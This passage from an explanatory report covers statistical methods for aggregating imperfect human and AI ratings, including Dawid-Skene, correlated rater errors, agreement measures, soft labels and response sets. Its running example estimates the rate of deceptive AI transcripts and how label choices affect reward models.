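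Edwards and colleagues also show how uncertain the corrected estimate can be. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. An earlier study had put the test's true positive rate at 94.1% and its false positive rate at 3.1%, which gives a corrected estimate of 2.4%. The standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself, mainly because the false positive rate came from only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive. If two had tested positive, the corrected estimate would have been negative, which is impossible and therefore at least a warning that the assumed error rates do not fit the data.

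A developer could measure raters' error rates on transcripts where the truth is known, such as scripted lies. But scripted lies may be easier to spot than real ones. If raters catch only 60% of real lies, the corrected rate in the running example is 23.3% instead of 16.8%.

### The Dawid-Skene algorithm

Often nobody knows the raters' error rates. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate them from the ratings alone, using patient records as their example. Their model is a latent class model, meaning that each item's true class is hidden. The algorithm has four steps.

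1. Guess a label for each item, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true, and calculate the overall rate of "yes" and each rater's true and false positive rates.
3. Use these figures to calculate the probability that each item is really a "yes".
4. Repeat step 2 with the probabilities in place of the guesses, so that an item with a 90% probability counts as nine tenths of a "yes" and one tenth of a "no". Then repeat step 3, and continue until the figures stop changing.

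Suppose the current estimates are a deception rate of 15% and the same error rates as before, 80% and 5%. For a transcript with two "yes" votes and one "no", the two possibilities have these weights:

deceptive: 0.15 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.0192

honest: 0.85 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0020

The probability of deception is 0.0192/(0.0192 + 0.0020), or about 90%. The same calculation for the other transcripts gives the following.

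| Votes | Transcripts | Probability of deception | Expected number deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three "yes" | 65 | 99.9% | 64.9 |
| Two "yes", one "no" | 60 | 90% | 54.3 |
| One "yes", two "no" | 90 | 11% | 10.0 |
| Three "no" | 585 | 0.2% | 1.0 |
| Total | 800 | | 130.2 (16.3%) |

This is only one update, and the starting figure of 15% still holds the result down. If the developer assumes that all raters have the same error rates and keeps going, the algorithm settles on a true positive rate of 77%, a false positive rate of 4% and a deception rate of 17.5%. (It is a coincidence that weighting by length gave the same figure. That calculation covered all 1,000 transcripts and took the majority votes as correct.)

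The Dawid-Skene method is most useful when some raters are much better than others. A "yes" from a rater who flags 80% of lies and 5% of honest transcripts multiplies the odds of deception by 16, while a "yes" from one who flags 60% of lies and 30% of honest transcripts only doubles them. A majority vote counts both equally. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on simulated ratings of AI systems. Dawid-Skene came closer to the true scores, especially when up to 40% of the raters were deliberately unreliable. On a real dataset of abusive conversations, where raters were unanimous on 78% of items, both methods ranked the systems identically.

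### Raters who saw only some items

Few datasets have a rating from every rater on every item. Bonagiri and colleagues use the usual solution, which is to multiply only the probabilities of the ratings that exist. With the figures above, a transcript whose only rating is "no" has a 3.6% chance of being deceptive.

This calculation treats the two missing ratings as uninformative. Suppose instead that raters skip 30% of deceptive transcripts and 10% of honest ones. A transcript with one "no" and two skips then has about a 21% chance of being deceptive, because the skips are evidence of deception. For the 200 transcripts with no ratings, the model has no error rates to apply, so it gives each one the overall rate of deception, which amounts to assuming that they resemble the rated ones.

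How a developer assigns transcripts to raters also affects the estimated error rates. If the best rater gets the hardest transcripts, that rater will make more mistakes than colleagues with easy ones and may appear less accurate. Random assignment prevents this, as long as raters share enough transcripts for the model to compare them.

"Cannot tell" needs no special treatment, since the model allows any number of answer options. If raters answer "cannot tell" for 20% of deceptive transcripts and 5% of honest ones, each such answer multiplies the odds of deception by four.

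### Too few raters for the unknowns

With yes-or-no ratings, the model has two unknown error rates for each rater, plus the overall rate. *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) compares the number of these unknowns with the number of independent counts in the data.

| Raters who rate every item | Unknowns | Independent counts |
|---|---|---|
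| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |

Three raters are therefore the minimum unless the analyst adds assumptions. With three, the model has just enough free parameters to match the counts, so a good fit is no evidence that its assumptions are true. Using the third rater only to break ties saves money but leaves five independent counts for estimating seven unknowns.

Hui and Walter (1980) showed in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* that two tests are enough if researchers use both in two populations with different rates of disease, and each test's error rates are the same in both populations. This gives six independent counts from which to estimate six unknowns. They applied the method to two skin tests for tuberculosis, using data from a school district and a sanatorium. The model estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. Among 362 patients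 with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis, the tests had missed 3.0% and 3.3%.

A developer with two raters could try the same with short and long transcripts. But lies are probably harder to find in long transcripts, so the raters' error rates would differ between the two groups.

Every solution has a mirror image, in which the deceptive and honest labels are swapped. In the running example, the votes fit equally well if 82.5% of transcripts are deceptive and raters flag 4% of the deceptive ones and 77% of the honest ones. Analysts rule this out by assuming that raters do better than chance, which they cannot confirm from the votes alone.

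### Unequal difficulty and shared mistakes

The basic model assumes that, once an item's true label is fixed, one rater's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. This is false whenever some lies are harder to spot than others. Suppose 20% of transcripts are deceptive, and each rater flags 95% of the blatant half and 65% of the subtle half, for a true positive rate of 80%. With three such raters and a false positive rate of 5%, the model would estimate a true positive rate of 86% and a deception rate of 17.9%. It overestimates the true positive rate because raters who miss the same subtle lies agree with each other, and the model counts this agreement as evidence of accuracy.

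Some later models add a difficulty level for each item or a competence level for each rater. According to *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), two of these models, GLAD and MACE, still assume that raters' errors are otherwise unrelated.

A blind spot that all the raters share is worse. Suppose 200 of 1,000 transcripts are deceptive. In 160 of them the AI model states something false, and each of three raters notices 80% of the time. In the other 40 it misleads by leaving something out, and each rater flags these only 5% of the time, exactly as often as honest transcripts. The votes will look the same as if 16% of transcripts were deceptive and raters caught 80% of them, so the statistical model will estimate those figures instead of the true ones, 20% and 65%.

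About 34 of the 40 misleading omissions will get three "no" votes. The model gives every transcript with three "no" votes a 0.2% chance of being deceptive, but the true figure is about 5%. Adding raters who miss the same omissions makes the model more confident. The model fits the votes perfectly, so no test of its fit can reveal the problem. A specialist who checked a random 100 of the unanimous "no" transcripts against better evidence would find about five deceptive ones, whereas the model predicts almost none.

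If only some raters tend to make the same mistakes, the model may underestimate the accuracy of the others. Walter and Irwig describe three radiologists who examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills for thickening of the lining of the lungs. The model estimated that 5.4% of the men had it, compared with 4.5% by majority vote. It gave one radiologist a true positive rate of 64% and the other two about 75%. That radiologist may have been less accurate, but the data would also look like this if the other two tended to make the same mistakes.

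Statistical checks do not help much in deciding between such explanations. In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) simulated about half a million datasets with four medical tests, two of which had related errors. Common checks identified the correct pair in only 10–12% of datasets, and wrongly suggested a link between the other two tests in 50–65%. In the typical scenario, the model overstated the true positive rates of the related tests by about nine percentage points. It also tended to underestimate how common the disease was.

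Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, recommend allowing for related errors even when researchers are unsure that they exist, because doing so reduced precision only slightly in their simulations. But they had five tests, and three raters provide no spare information for estimating the extra unknowns. They also found substantial bias when they treated one imperfect test as a perfect reference standard, so relying on a single expert is not a safe alternative.

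### Panels of AI judges

Related errors are a particular problem for AI judges, which often learn from similar data. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference standard for each of the 1,000 items was the most common answer among 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, which gives

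effective number of votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges agreed on 319 items, but 9% of those answers were wrong. Dawid-Skene and a vote weighted by accuracy recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy in any of Kohli's datasets, even when they could use the correct answers. Some answers counted as wrong may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since people also disagreed about many of these items, but that does little to justify using the panel in place of people.

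Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, give an example with three judges in which the independence model gives the wrong label a probability close to 1, even though it uses the correct error rates for every judge. They also prove that in some cases where each judge is better than chance, the independence model keeps mislabelling a fixed share of items however many judges are added, while a model that captures the links between judges makes almost no errors. Their method estimates those links and did better than older methods on three real datasets, but it could not detect a mistake that every judge always makes.

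Some teams use the model's own uncertainty to choose which verdicts people should check. This would miss the worst cases because the model can be confident and wrong, as *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) notes.

### When the dispute is about values

A latent class model treats every disagreement as an error by at least one rater. Suppose 80 of the 800 rated transcripts contain insincere praise but nothing else misleading, and only one of the three raters counts this as deception. The model will probably estimate a high false-alarm rate for that rater and give their "yes" less weight on every transcript, including those with false statements about facts. If two of the raters had counted the praise as deception, the model would probably have labelled it deceptive, so the estimated truth depends on which raters the developer hired.

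Walter and Irwig likewise note that doctors who agree least with the majority may be using different criteria and are not necessarily less accurate. Bonagiri and colleagues warn that a model like theirs could hide genuine minority views. Before fitting such a model, the developer should read some transcripts where a supposedly bad rater was outvoted. If the rater's answers follow a consistent rule, the developer should first revisit the definition of deception.

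### Reassigning unclassifiable deaths

Public health researchers also divide unclear cases between categories. Death certificates often give a cause that is too vague to be useful, such as old age, or one that is only the last stage of another disease, such as heart failure. The Global Burden of Disease study, which compares causes of death across countries, calls these entries "garbage codes". It reassigns the deaths to more specific causes, using evidence such as other conditions on the certificate, statistical models and expert judgement.

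The simplest rule divides deaths with an unclear cause in proportion to the deaths that already have a clear one. Suppose a region records 300 deaths from coronary disease, 100 from lung disease and 100 from "heart failure" that either disease could have caused. The rule adds 75 to coronary disease and 25 to lung disease. This keeps the unclear deaths in the total without assigning them all to the same default cause.

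Critics object that the result depends on assumptions readers can rarely check. Doctors may write "heart failure" mainly when a patient died at home without tests, and those patients may have had different diseases from the rest. If lung disease caused half of the 100 deaths, its total should be 150, not 125. The reassigned deaths also look like ordinary data in the final table, so a later researcher may treat the assumed proportions as a finding. A developer who splits "cannot tell" transcripts this way should publish the original counts beside the adjusted ones and show how the result changes under other splits.

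### Krippendorff's alpha

Many researchers do not estimate error rates at all and report a measure of agreement instead. Krippendorff's alpha is popular because it works with any number of raters and does not require everyone to rate everything. Its formula is

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

As with kappa, an alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. To find the observed disagreement, the analyst compares every pair of ratings of the same item, weighting the pairs so that each item counts in proportion to its number of ratings. Items with fewer than two ratings have no pairs, so they drop out. Alpha uses only the available pairs and doesn't fill in missing ratings.

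In the running example, one eighth of the pairs disagree and about 28% would disagree by chance, so alpha is 1 − 0.125/0.281, or 0.55. The 200 unrated transcripts don't affect this figure. If raters had also skipped half of the 150 disputed transcripts, alpha would have risen to 0.71 without anyone becoming more consistent, so a high alpha may mean only that the difficult items are missing.

Alpha also depends on how common the behaviour is, as Walter and Irwig point out for kappa and other measures of agreement. If raters flag 80% of deceptive transcripts and 5% of honest ones, alpha is about 0.56 when 20% of transcripts are deceptive but only 0.18 when 2% are. A developer who compared the two figures might wrongly conclude that the raters with the lower alpha were careless.

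Alpha also doesn't show whether the raters are right, since raters with the same blind spot agree with each other. In *All that Glitters*, Hardy (2025) studied ratings of classroom teaching and found that standard measures could hide the poor quality of expert labels. Some AI models appeared to outperform people by those measures, but methods that allowed for unreliable labels revealed racial biases and reliance on misleading cues.

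### How many ratings each item needs

A rater who is strict about one transcript is probably strict about others. Treating 100 ratings from that rater as if they came from 100 people exaggerates the evidence for a difference between two AI models. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured how much this matters.

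The researchers used real datasets that identify each rater, including DICES, in which 123 people each judged the safety of the same 350 conversations, and a set of online comments that people rated for toxicity in batches of 20. From these they built simulated datasets by drawing items and raters at random, with replacement, which they call multi-level sampling. They simulated two models, one that answered as the human raters did and another that did the same except that they randomly changed 30% of its answers. They then looked for the smallest number of ratings that showed a statistically significant difference between the two.

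One version drew raters separately for each item, which ignores each rater's habits. The other drew one set of raters and kept it for the whole dataset or batch. The table shows the total number of ratings needed and, in brackets, the number per item that gave the clearest result.

| Dataset | Raters' habits | Comparing the most common answer | Comparing the shares of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
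| DICES | Ignored | 5,000 (40) | 1,000 (40) |
| DICES | Included | 5,000 (40) | 1,000 (100) |
| Toxicity | Ignored | 500 (1) | 500 (9) |
| Toxicity | Included | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (20) |

When raters' habits were included, the toxicity comparison needed up to five times as many ratings. For DICES, the total number of ratings stayed the same, but the evidence was weaker, with the p-value for the most common answer rising from 0.019 to 0.045. When the researchers changed only 20% of the second model's answers, 2,500 ratings were enough to show a difference in the shares of each answer, but even 50,000 were not enough to show one in the most common answer. Reducing 100 ratings to a single label discards much of their information about a small difference.

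There is no single right number of ratings per item, but the usual three to five look too few for comparing the share of raters who chose each answer on contested material. Pandita and colleagues recommend collecting more, and their results support this for DICES. The toxicity figures are less reliable, because few people rated each comment and the simulation had to reuse their answers.

Copying these numbers for a study of deception would also be a mistake, because 1,000 ratings at 100 per item cover only ten items. Ten were enough in the simulation because it spread the second model's faults at random over all the items. A real model may deceive users only in certain situations, and ten transcripts could easily include none of them.

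## Keeping disagreement in the labels

Adjudication and latent class models are both ways to find one right answer for each item. Some items don't have one, because careful people can interpret the same reply, or the question about it, in different ways. For these items, a developer can keep the range of opinion in the dataset. This changes what the developer asks raters, what the dataset stores and what a model learns from it.

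### Offering "don't know"

The simplest way to avoid forcing an answer is to offer a "don't know" option. Survey researchers disagree about whether this helps. People without an opinion may guess if they can choose only "support" or "oppose", but people with an opinion may choose "don't know" to save effort. *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (Krosnick et al., 2002) used nine experiments from three household surveys and found that such options appealed most to the least educated respondents. It concluded that offering the option discourages people from working out what they think, so a survey loses answers without getting better ones. Many survey organisations follow the paper's advice to leave the option out.

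Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, tested this advice on an online panel of 4,810 Americans. Everyone answered the same eight policy questions and could skip any of them, but only a random half saw a "don't know" option. People without the option left 10 of 19,240 answers blank, while those with it gave no opinion on 2,868 (15%), rising to 38.5% on the estate tax. A skip button is a poor substitute for "don't know". If a rating platform offers only "yes", "no" and a way to skip, many of its "yes" and "no" answers may come from raters who could not tell.

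Both theories predict more "don't know" answers, so the increase alone does not show which is right. But people who saw the option and still gave an opinion were surer of it than people who had no such option, especially on the estate tax. This suggests that many of those who chose "don't know" really were unsure. Low effort is not ruled out, since someone who could have formed an opinion with a minute's thought would also have been unsure.

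The effect of offering a "don't know" option depended on whether those answers were counted in the total. When they were, average support for the policies fell from 67.3% to 58.8%. Among people who gave an opinion, support changed by only about one percentage point, which could be chance. Some of the larger changes were among people who knew little about politics. When they had to choose, they split almost evenly on whether to keep the estate tax, but when they could say "don't know", only 39% of those with an opinion wanted to keep it. Random guessing would produce this pattern, because it pulls results towards 50%. On three of the eight questions, however, having to choose did not move this group's answers towards 50%.

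Random guessing distorts the reported rate more when the behaviour is rare. Suppose raters cannot judge a fifth of the transcripts and find deception in 2% of the rest. If they toss a coin for the ones they cannot judge, the reported rate will be 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 2%, or 11.6%. If they answer "no" instead, it will be 1.6%. Readers could not tell from either rate that raters had no basis for a fifth of their answers.

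To discourage raters from using "cannot tell" as a shortcut, the developer can ask anyone who chooses it to say what evidence is missing, so that choosing it takes at least as much work as answering "yes" or "no". The developer can also offer the option to a random half of the raters and compare the results, as Elkjær and Wlezien did.

### Letting raters mark every reasonable answer

"Cannot tell" suits a rater who lacks evidence, but another rater may have all the evidence and still find both answers reasonable, perhaps because the instructions don't specify whether flattery counts as deception. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares forced choice, where the rater must pick one option, with response sets, where the rater marks every option that seems reasonable.

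*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, separates three sources of variation in ratings: how people interpret the item, the errors they make, and the effect of having to choose one answer. Suppose 100 people judge whether a reply is deceptive. After careful thought, 20 would accept only "yes", 50 only "no", and 30 either answer. Three of the 30 make an error and overlook the interpretation on which the reply is deceptive, so 27 accept both answers and 53 accept only "no". The form then makes the 27 choose one. If a third of them choose "yes", the result is 29 votes for "yes" and 71 for "no", although half of the 100 people would have accepted "yes" on reflection.

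In symbols, the model is

O = F(Eθ)

where θ lists the share of people with each response set after careful thought, E contains the error rates, F contains the chances of choosing each option from each response set, and O lists the resulting vote shares. For a yes-or-no question this means

share choosing "yes" = share accepting only "yes" + f × share accepting both

where f is the chance that someone who accepts both answers will choose "yes". In the example, this is 20% + ⅓ × 27% = 29%. If f were two thirds, it would be 38%, with no change in anyone's opinion of the reply.

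The votes alone cannot show which part of the formula produced them. A 29% "yes" vote could also come from 29 people who accept only "yes" and 71 who accept only "no". Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even if raters make no errors, forced-choice votes reveal the response sets only when every possible response set has its own option. For a yes-or-no question, the developer can do this by adding "maybe" and telling raters to use it whenever both answers seem reasonable. "Maybe" should be separate from "cannot tell", because a clearer question would help with "maybe" answers, while better evidence would help with "cannot tell" answers.

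Forced choice can also lead a developer to pick the wrong AI judge. Suppose people are asked whether replies are deceptive. They accept only "yes" for 10% of replies, only "no" for 60% and either answer for 30%, and they choose "no" whenever they accept both. One judge accepts the same answers as people do but chooses "yes" when it accepts both, so it agrees with them on 70% of replies. A second judge never accepts both answers. It chooses "yes" for the same 10% and "no" for the rest, so it agrees with people on every reply. A developer who picks the judge with the higher agreement would choose the second, which would block only 10% of replies. To block every reply that people could reasonably call deceptive, the developer would need the first, which would block the right 40%.

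Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 real rating tasks. Judges selected by the standard forced-choice methods performed up to 31% worse than judges selected with response sets, though a gap that large was not typical. The existing datasets contained only forced-choice human ratings, so the researchers simulated the human response sets. They varied the chance that someone who had chosen the negative option would also have accepted the positive one, using the range they had measured in language models, which was about 10% to 53% for the fluency of summaries. The experiment therefore shows how badly the standard methods could fail if people are like language models in this respect, but not how often they fail in practice.

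The choice of method mattered on some tasks but not others. In the earlier version, on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the same judge came first for agreement with people and for the accuracy of its estimated rate. On the fluency of summaries, one common measure of agreement ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo highest, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated the share of fluent summaries most accurately. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error.

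Marking every reasonable answer may take raters longer than choosing one, and a developer with an existing dataset cannot easily start again. Guerdan and colleagues suggest asking people to rate a small part of such a dataset both ways and using the results to estimate how they choose when they accept more than one answer. In their simulations, 100 such pairs of ratings worked almost as well as having raters mark every reasonable answer for every item. The method assumes that raters choose between answers they find reasonable in much the same way, which may be false if, for instance, cautious raters choose "yes" and others choose "no".

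If only forced-choice votes are available, they recommend comparing the judge's whole distribution of answers with the human one. The measure that often did best in their tests was the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

Σ h log(h/j)

where h is the share of people who choose an option, j is the share of repeated runs in which the judge chooses it, and the sum covers all the options. A perfect match scores 0. Suppose two thirds of people answer "yes". A judge that answers "yes" 99% of the time agrees with the majority but scores 0.91. One that answers "yes" 45% of the time disagrees with the majority but scores 0.10, because its answers are much closer to the real spread of opinion.

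### What a vote share measures

A dataset can keep disagreement by storing every rating separately, along with the rater's code, the date and the options on the form. Analysts can still calculate a majority from these ratings, which would be lost if the dataset stored only the majority. The dataset can also include a soft label for each item, which records a probability or a share of votes instead of one category. For example, a transcript with two "yes" votes and one "no" has a soft label of 67% "yes".

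In the running example, the 800 rated transcripts received 2,400 votes, of which 65 × 3 + 60 × 2 + 90 × 1 = 405 were "yes". The mean share of "yes" votes, which is the chance that a randomly chosen vote on a randomly chosen transcript is "yes", is therefore 16.9%. The majority rate, which is the share of transcripts that at least two of the three raters called deceptive, is 15.6%.

The mean share and the majority rate are close here only because of how the votes happened to fall. If 405 transcripts had received one "yes" each, the mean share would still be 16.9%, but the majority rate would be zero. If 202 transcripts had received two "yes" votes each and another had received one, the majority rate would be 25.3%. If a developer reports only the mean share, readers cannot tell whether raters clearly identified a few deceptive transcripts or had scattered doubts about many.

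If raters come from the same pool, adding more of them to each transcript makes the mean share more precise without systematically raising or lowering it. Adding raters can, however, shift the majority rate, or the rate produced by a rule that counts a transcript as deceptive on a single "yes". False alarms and missed lies still affect the mean share, so it estimates how people vote rather than how often the model deceives.

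Votes on the same transcript also tend to be alike, so the 2,400 votes are not independent. A formula that treats them as independent gives a standard error of 0.8 percentage points for the mean share. Treating each transcript as one observation gives 1.1 points.

A simple way to report the disagreement is to add an "undecided" category. Of the 800 rated transcripts, 8.1% were unanimously "yes", 73.1% unanimously "no" and 18.8% undecided. The 200 unrated transcripts belong on a separate line, because nobody knows whether raters would have disagreed about them. The undecided group may itself be mixed, since a two-to-one vote can come from three people who each think both answers are reasonable or from three who are each certain. Only response sets or a question about confidence would distinguish the two cases.

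### Who answered, and what they were asked

A majority label can hide a consistent difference between groups of raters. Suppose 100 people judge whether a joke about a regional accent is harmful, and 20 of them come from that region. If 15 of the 20 say "yes", along with 24 of the other 80, the total is 39% and the majority label is "not harmful", although three quarters of the raters from the region disagree. If half of the raters had come from the region and each group had said "yes" at the same rate as before, the total would have been 52.5% and the label would have been "harmful".

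With three raters per item, the developer would probably never notice. If each rater had a 20% chance of coming from the region, about half of all items would have no rater from there. DICES, a 2023 dataset with 123 safety ratings per conversation, allows much better comparisons. If two groups each made up about half the raters, the margin of error on the difference between them would be up to 18 percentage points for a single conversation. Averaging over all 350 conversations would reduce the margin, but there is a limit, because the same 123 people rated every conversation and may not be typical of their groups.

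To allow such comparisons, the dataset needs to record the facts about each rater that are relevant to the question, such as age group, country or first language. Kraus and Kroll discuss a classifier for religious speech and expect people's judgements of an expression of pity that ends with "Bless them!" to differ, partly according to where they live and who they are. With these details, the developer can weight the groups to match the people who will use the system. But collecting them creates a privacy risk, especially if the pool of raters is so small that a few details could identify someone.

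Disagreement also depends on the form of the question. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, took 720 pairs of chatbot answers from a dataset Anthropic published for training models. They asked 33 students to rate each answer from 1 to 5 and, at another time, to choose the better answer in each pair. Two students judged each item in both formats. Agreement was similar, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for choices, but the two sets of items with large disagreements overlapped by only about 25%. A student's ratings and choices implied the same preference in just 60% of cases.

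Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few items are ambiguous in every format, though the true number is probably higher than their figures suggest. With two raters per item, a single slip can create or hide a disagreement, so the two sets of disputed items would differ somewhat even if each item had a fixed level of difficulty. The result is still a good reason for a developer to record how raters were asked, and not to assume that an item disputed in one format is disputed in every other.

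### What a model learns from disputed items

Developers often train classifiers by minimising the cross-entropy loss,

−[p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)]

where p is the label and q is the classifier's predicted probability of "yes". With a hard label, p is 0 or 1, so a two-to-one "yes" counts exactly like a unanimous one. With a soft label, p can be 67%, and the loss is lowest when the classifier predicts 67%. Training on each vote separately, with a third of the usual weight, has the same effect, because the loss changes in direct proportion to p.

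Suppose a classifier cannot distinguish between the transcripts in a large group, and each rater independently has a two-thirds chance of saying "yes" to each one. Three raters will all say "yes" to 8 in 27 of these transcripts and all say "no" to 1 in 27. At least two of the three will say "yes" to 20 in 27. The probability of "yes" that the classifier learns to predict for this group depends on how the developer treats the split votes.

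| Labels used in training | Learned probability of "yes" | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Vote shares | 67% | 0.69 |
| Majority of three | 74% | 1.05 |
| Unanimous items only | 89% | 2.08 |

Dropping the split votes makes the classifier much more confident, although the raters' opinions are the same in every row. If the odds that one rater says "yes" are o:1, the odds of "yes" among unanimous verdicts by three independent raters are o³:1. Here the odds rise from 2:1 to 8:1.

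The last column applies the same reasoning to a reward model, which gives each answer a score, r, and predicts which of two answers people will prefer. The usual formula is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two thirds of raters prefer A, a scoring model trained on vote shares learns a gap of log 2, or 0.69, between the two scores. Dropping split pairs triples the gap to 2.08. During reinforcement learning, developers usually reward a model for high scores and penalise it for moving too far from its original behaviour. Tripling every gap has the same effect as cutting that penalty to a third, so the model moves further towards whatever a modest majority prefers.

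Dropping split pairs also changes which comparisons the reward model is trained on. Three raters will agree by chance on a quarter of the pairs where opinion is evenly divided, but on 86% of the pairs where 95% of people prefer the same answer. Pairs where opinion is closely divided therefore become rare in the training data, which leaves the model fewer examples of differences that hardly matter. Ties provide such examples, because the model learns to score two tied answers equally if the developer gives the pair a soft label of 50%.

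Soft labels still leave a problem when people want different things. A pair that everyone considers equal gets the same 50% label as a pair that divides people evenly. If two thirds of users prefer long answers, a model that maximises its score will give everyone long answers, whether the reward gap is 0.69 or 2.08. Dsouza and Kovatchev cite research that trained reward models to distinguish between users with different preferences, which improved on existing methods by 10–25%.

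When they removed the items with large disagreements, about a tenth of the data, kappa for the paired choices rose from 0.43 to 0.72, and they describe what remained as high-quality training data. Kappa, like alpha, rises when disputed items are removed, so the increase is not evidence that a model trained on the remaining items would predict people's preferences better.

### Models that differ only where nobody knows the answer

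The way researchers handle unclear items can change a model's predictions without changing its test score. In *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025) studied 2,676 patients resuscitated after a cardiac arrest. The researchers knew whether 1,026 of them had recovered. The other 1,650 died after doctors withdrew life support, so nobody can know whether they would otherwise have recovered. For 1,428 of these 1,650 patients, three experts from a panel of 38 had independently estimated their chance of recovery with further treatment.

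The researchers trained ten models to predict recovery, each handling the unknown outcomes differently. The models performed almost identically on patients with known outcomes, with AUCs from 0.921 to 0.927. The researchers then applied the models to the patients with unknown outcomes. The table shows how many of these patients had a predicted chance of recovery of 1% or less under seven of the ten models. Doctors often use this threshold when deciding whether to withdraw life support.

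| Treatment of unknown outcomes in training | Patients at or below 1% |
|---|---|
| Leave out | 30.1% |
| Leave out, and weight the known outcomes | 31.0% |
| Count all as "no recovery" | 52.0% |
| Copy the outcome of the most similar patient | 23.4% |
| Use each expert's estimate | 6.7% |
| Use the most optimistic expert's estimate | 0.6% |
| Add only cases where all three experts saw almost no chance, and apply weights | 42.7% |

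For 323 patients, or 19.6%, at least one model predicted a chance of recovery of 1% or less while another predicted more than 10%. Part of the variation probably arises because Schoeffer and colleagues converted each expert answer to the top of its range, so "small chance", which meant 5–10%, became 10%. This would make several of the models that used expert estimates more optimistic. But it cannot explain all the variation, because the models also ranked patients differently. For each of 74 patients, at least one of the ten models ranked their chance of recovery in the top third and at least one other ranked it in the bottom third.

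Deception detectors could differ in the same way. A developer might train several detectors, each handling the 350 disputed and unrated transcripts differently, and find that they all score equally well on the 650 unanimous ones. Running them on the 350 would show how much the handling matters. If the detectors disagree there, the developer can get better evidence or more ratings for a random sample of those transcripts, which the doctors could not do.

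For cases that nobody can settle, Schoeffer and colleagues recommend predicting something else that is useful and that people can determine. For example, a detector could predict the share of raters who would call a transcript deceptive. The developer could test that prediction by collecting more votes, even if no one could establish what the model intended.

### When a single answer is better

When a question has a right answer, keeping the disagreement preserves mistakes, such as the verdict of a rater who never checked the log. Kraus and Kroll point out that some answers are slips even in subjective tasks. Response sets do not prevent carelessness, since a rater can mark both answers to avoid thinking, just as a survey respondent can choose "don't know".

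Even when raters are trying hard, a vote share is a poor estimate of the probability that something is true. With the error rates used in the previous section, a transcript with two "yes" votes out of three is about 90% likely to be deceptive, though its soft label would be 67%, and one with a single "yes" is about 11% likely to be deceptive, though its soft label would be 33%. A detector trained on these shares would learn to predict how raters vote, including their mistakes.

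Three votes are also too few to show how divided people are about a particular transcript. If two out of three say "yes", the 95% confidence interval for the share of all potential raters who would say "yes" runs from about 9% to 99%. This matters less in training, where the errors partly cancel over many similar items, than in judging whether one transcript is controversial.

Deciding whether to block a reply or release a model also requires a threshold. Guerdan and colleagues call the choice of threshold a policy choice and note that the creators of Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments, label a comment toxic if at least half of its raters do. In the running example, a threshold of one half flags 125 transcripts and a threshold of one third flags 215. Storing the votes lets the developer apply different thresholds to the same ratings, such as one for a cautious content filter and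 another for a published deception rate. The developer should choose each threshold before seeing the results, as with the range for a sensitivity analysis.

Soft labels also depend on who answered. Suppose ten people open a disturbing transcript and five of them would call it harmful, but three of those five find it too upsetting and leave without rating it. That leaves two "yes" votes and five "no" votes, so the soft label is 29% instead of 50%. Users of the dataset can't tell that ratings are missing unless it also records the three people who left.

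Transcripts with no votes have no soft label. In the running example, the mean share of 16.9% therefore covers only the 800 rated transcripts. The worst-case bounds for all 1,000 are 13.5% and 33.5%, which are as far apart as the bounds for the majority rate.
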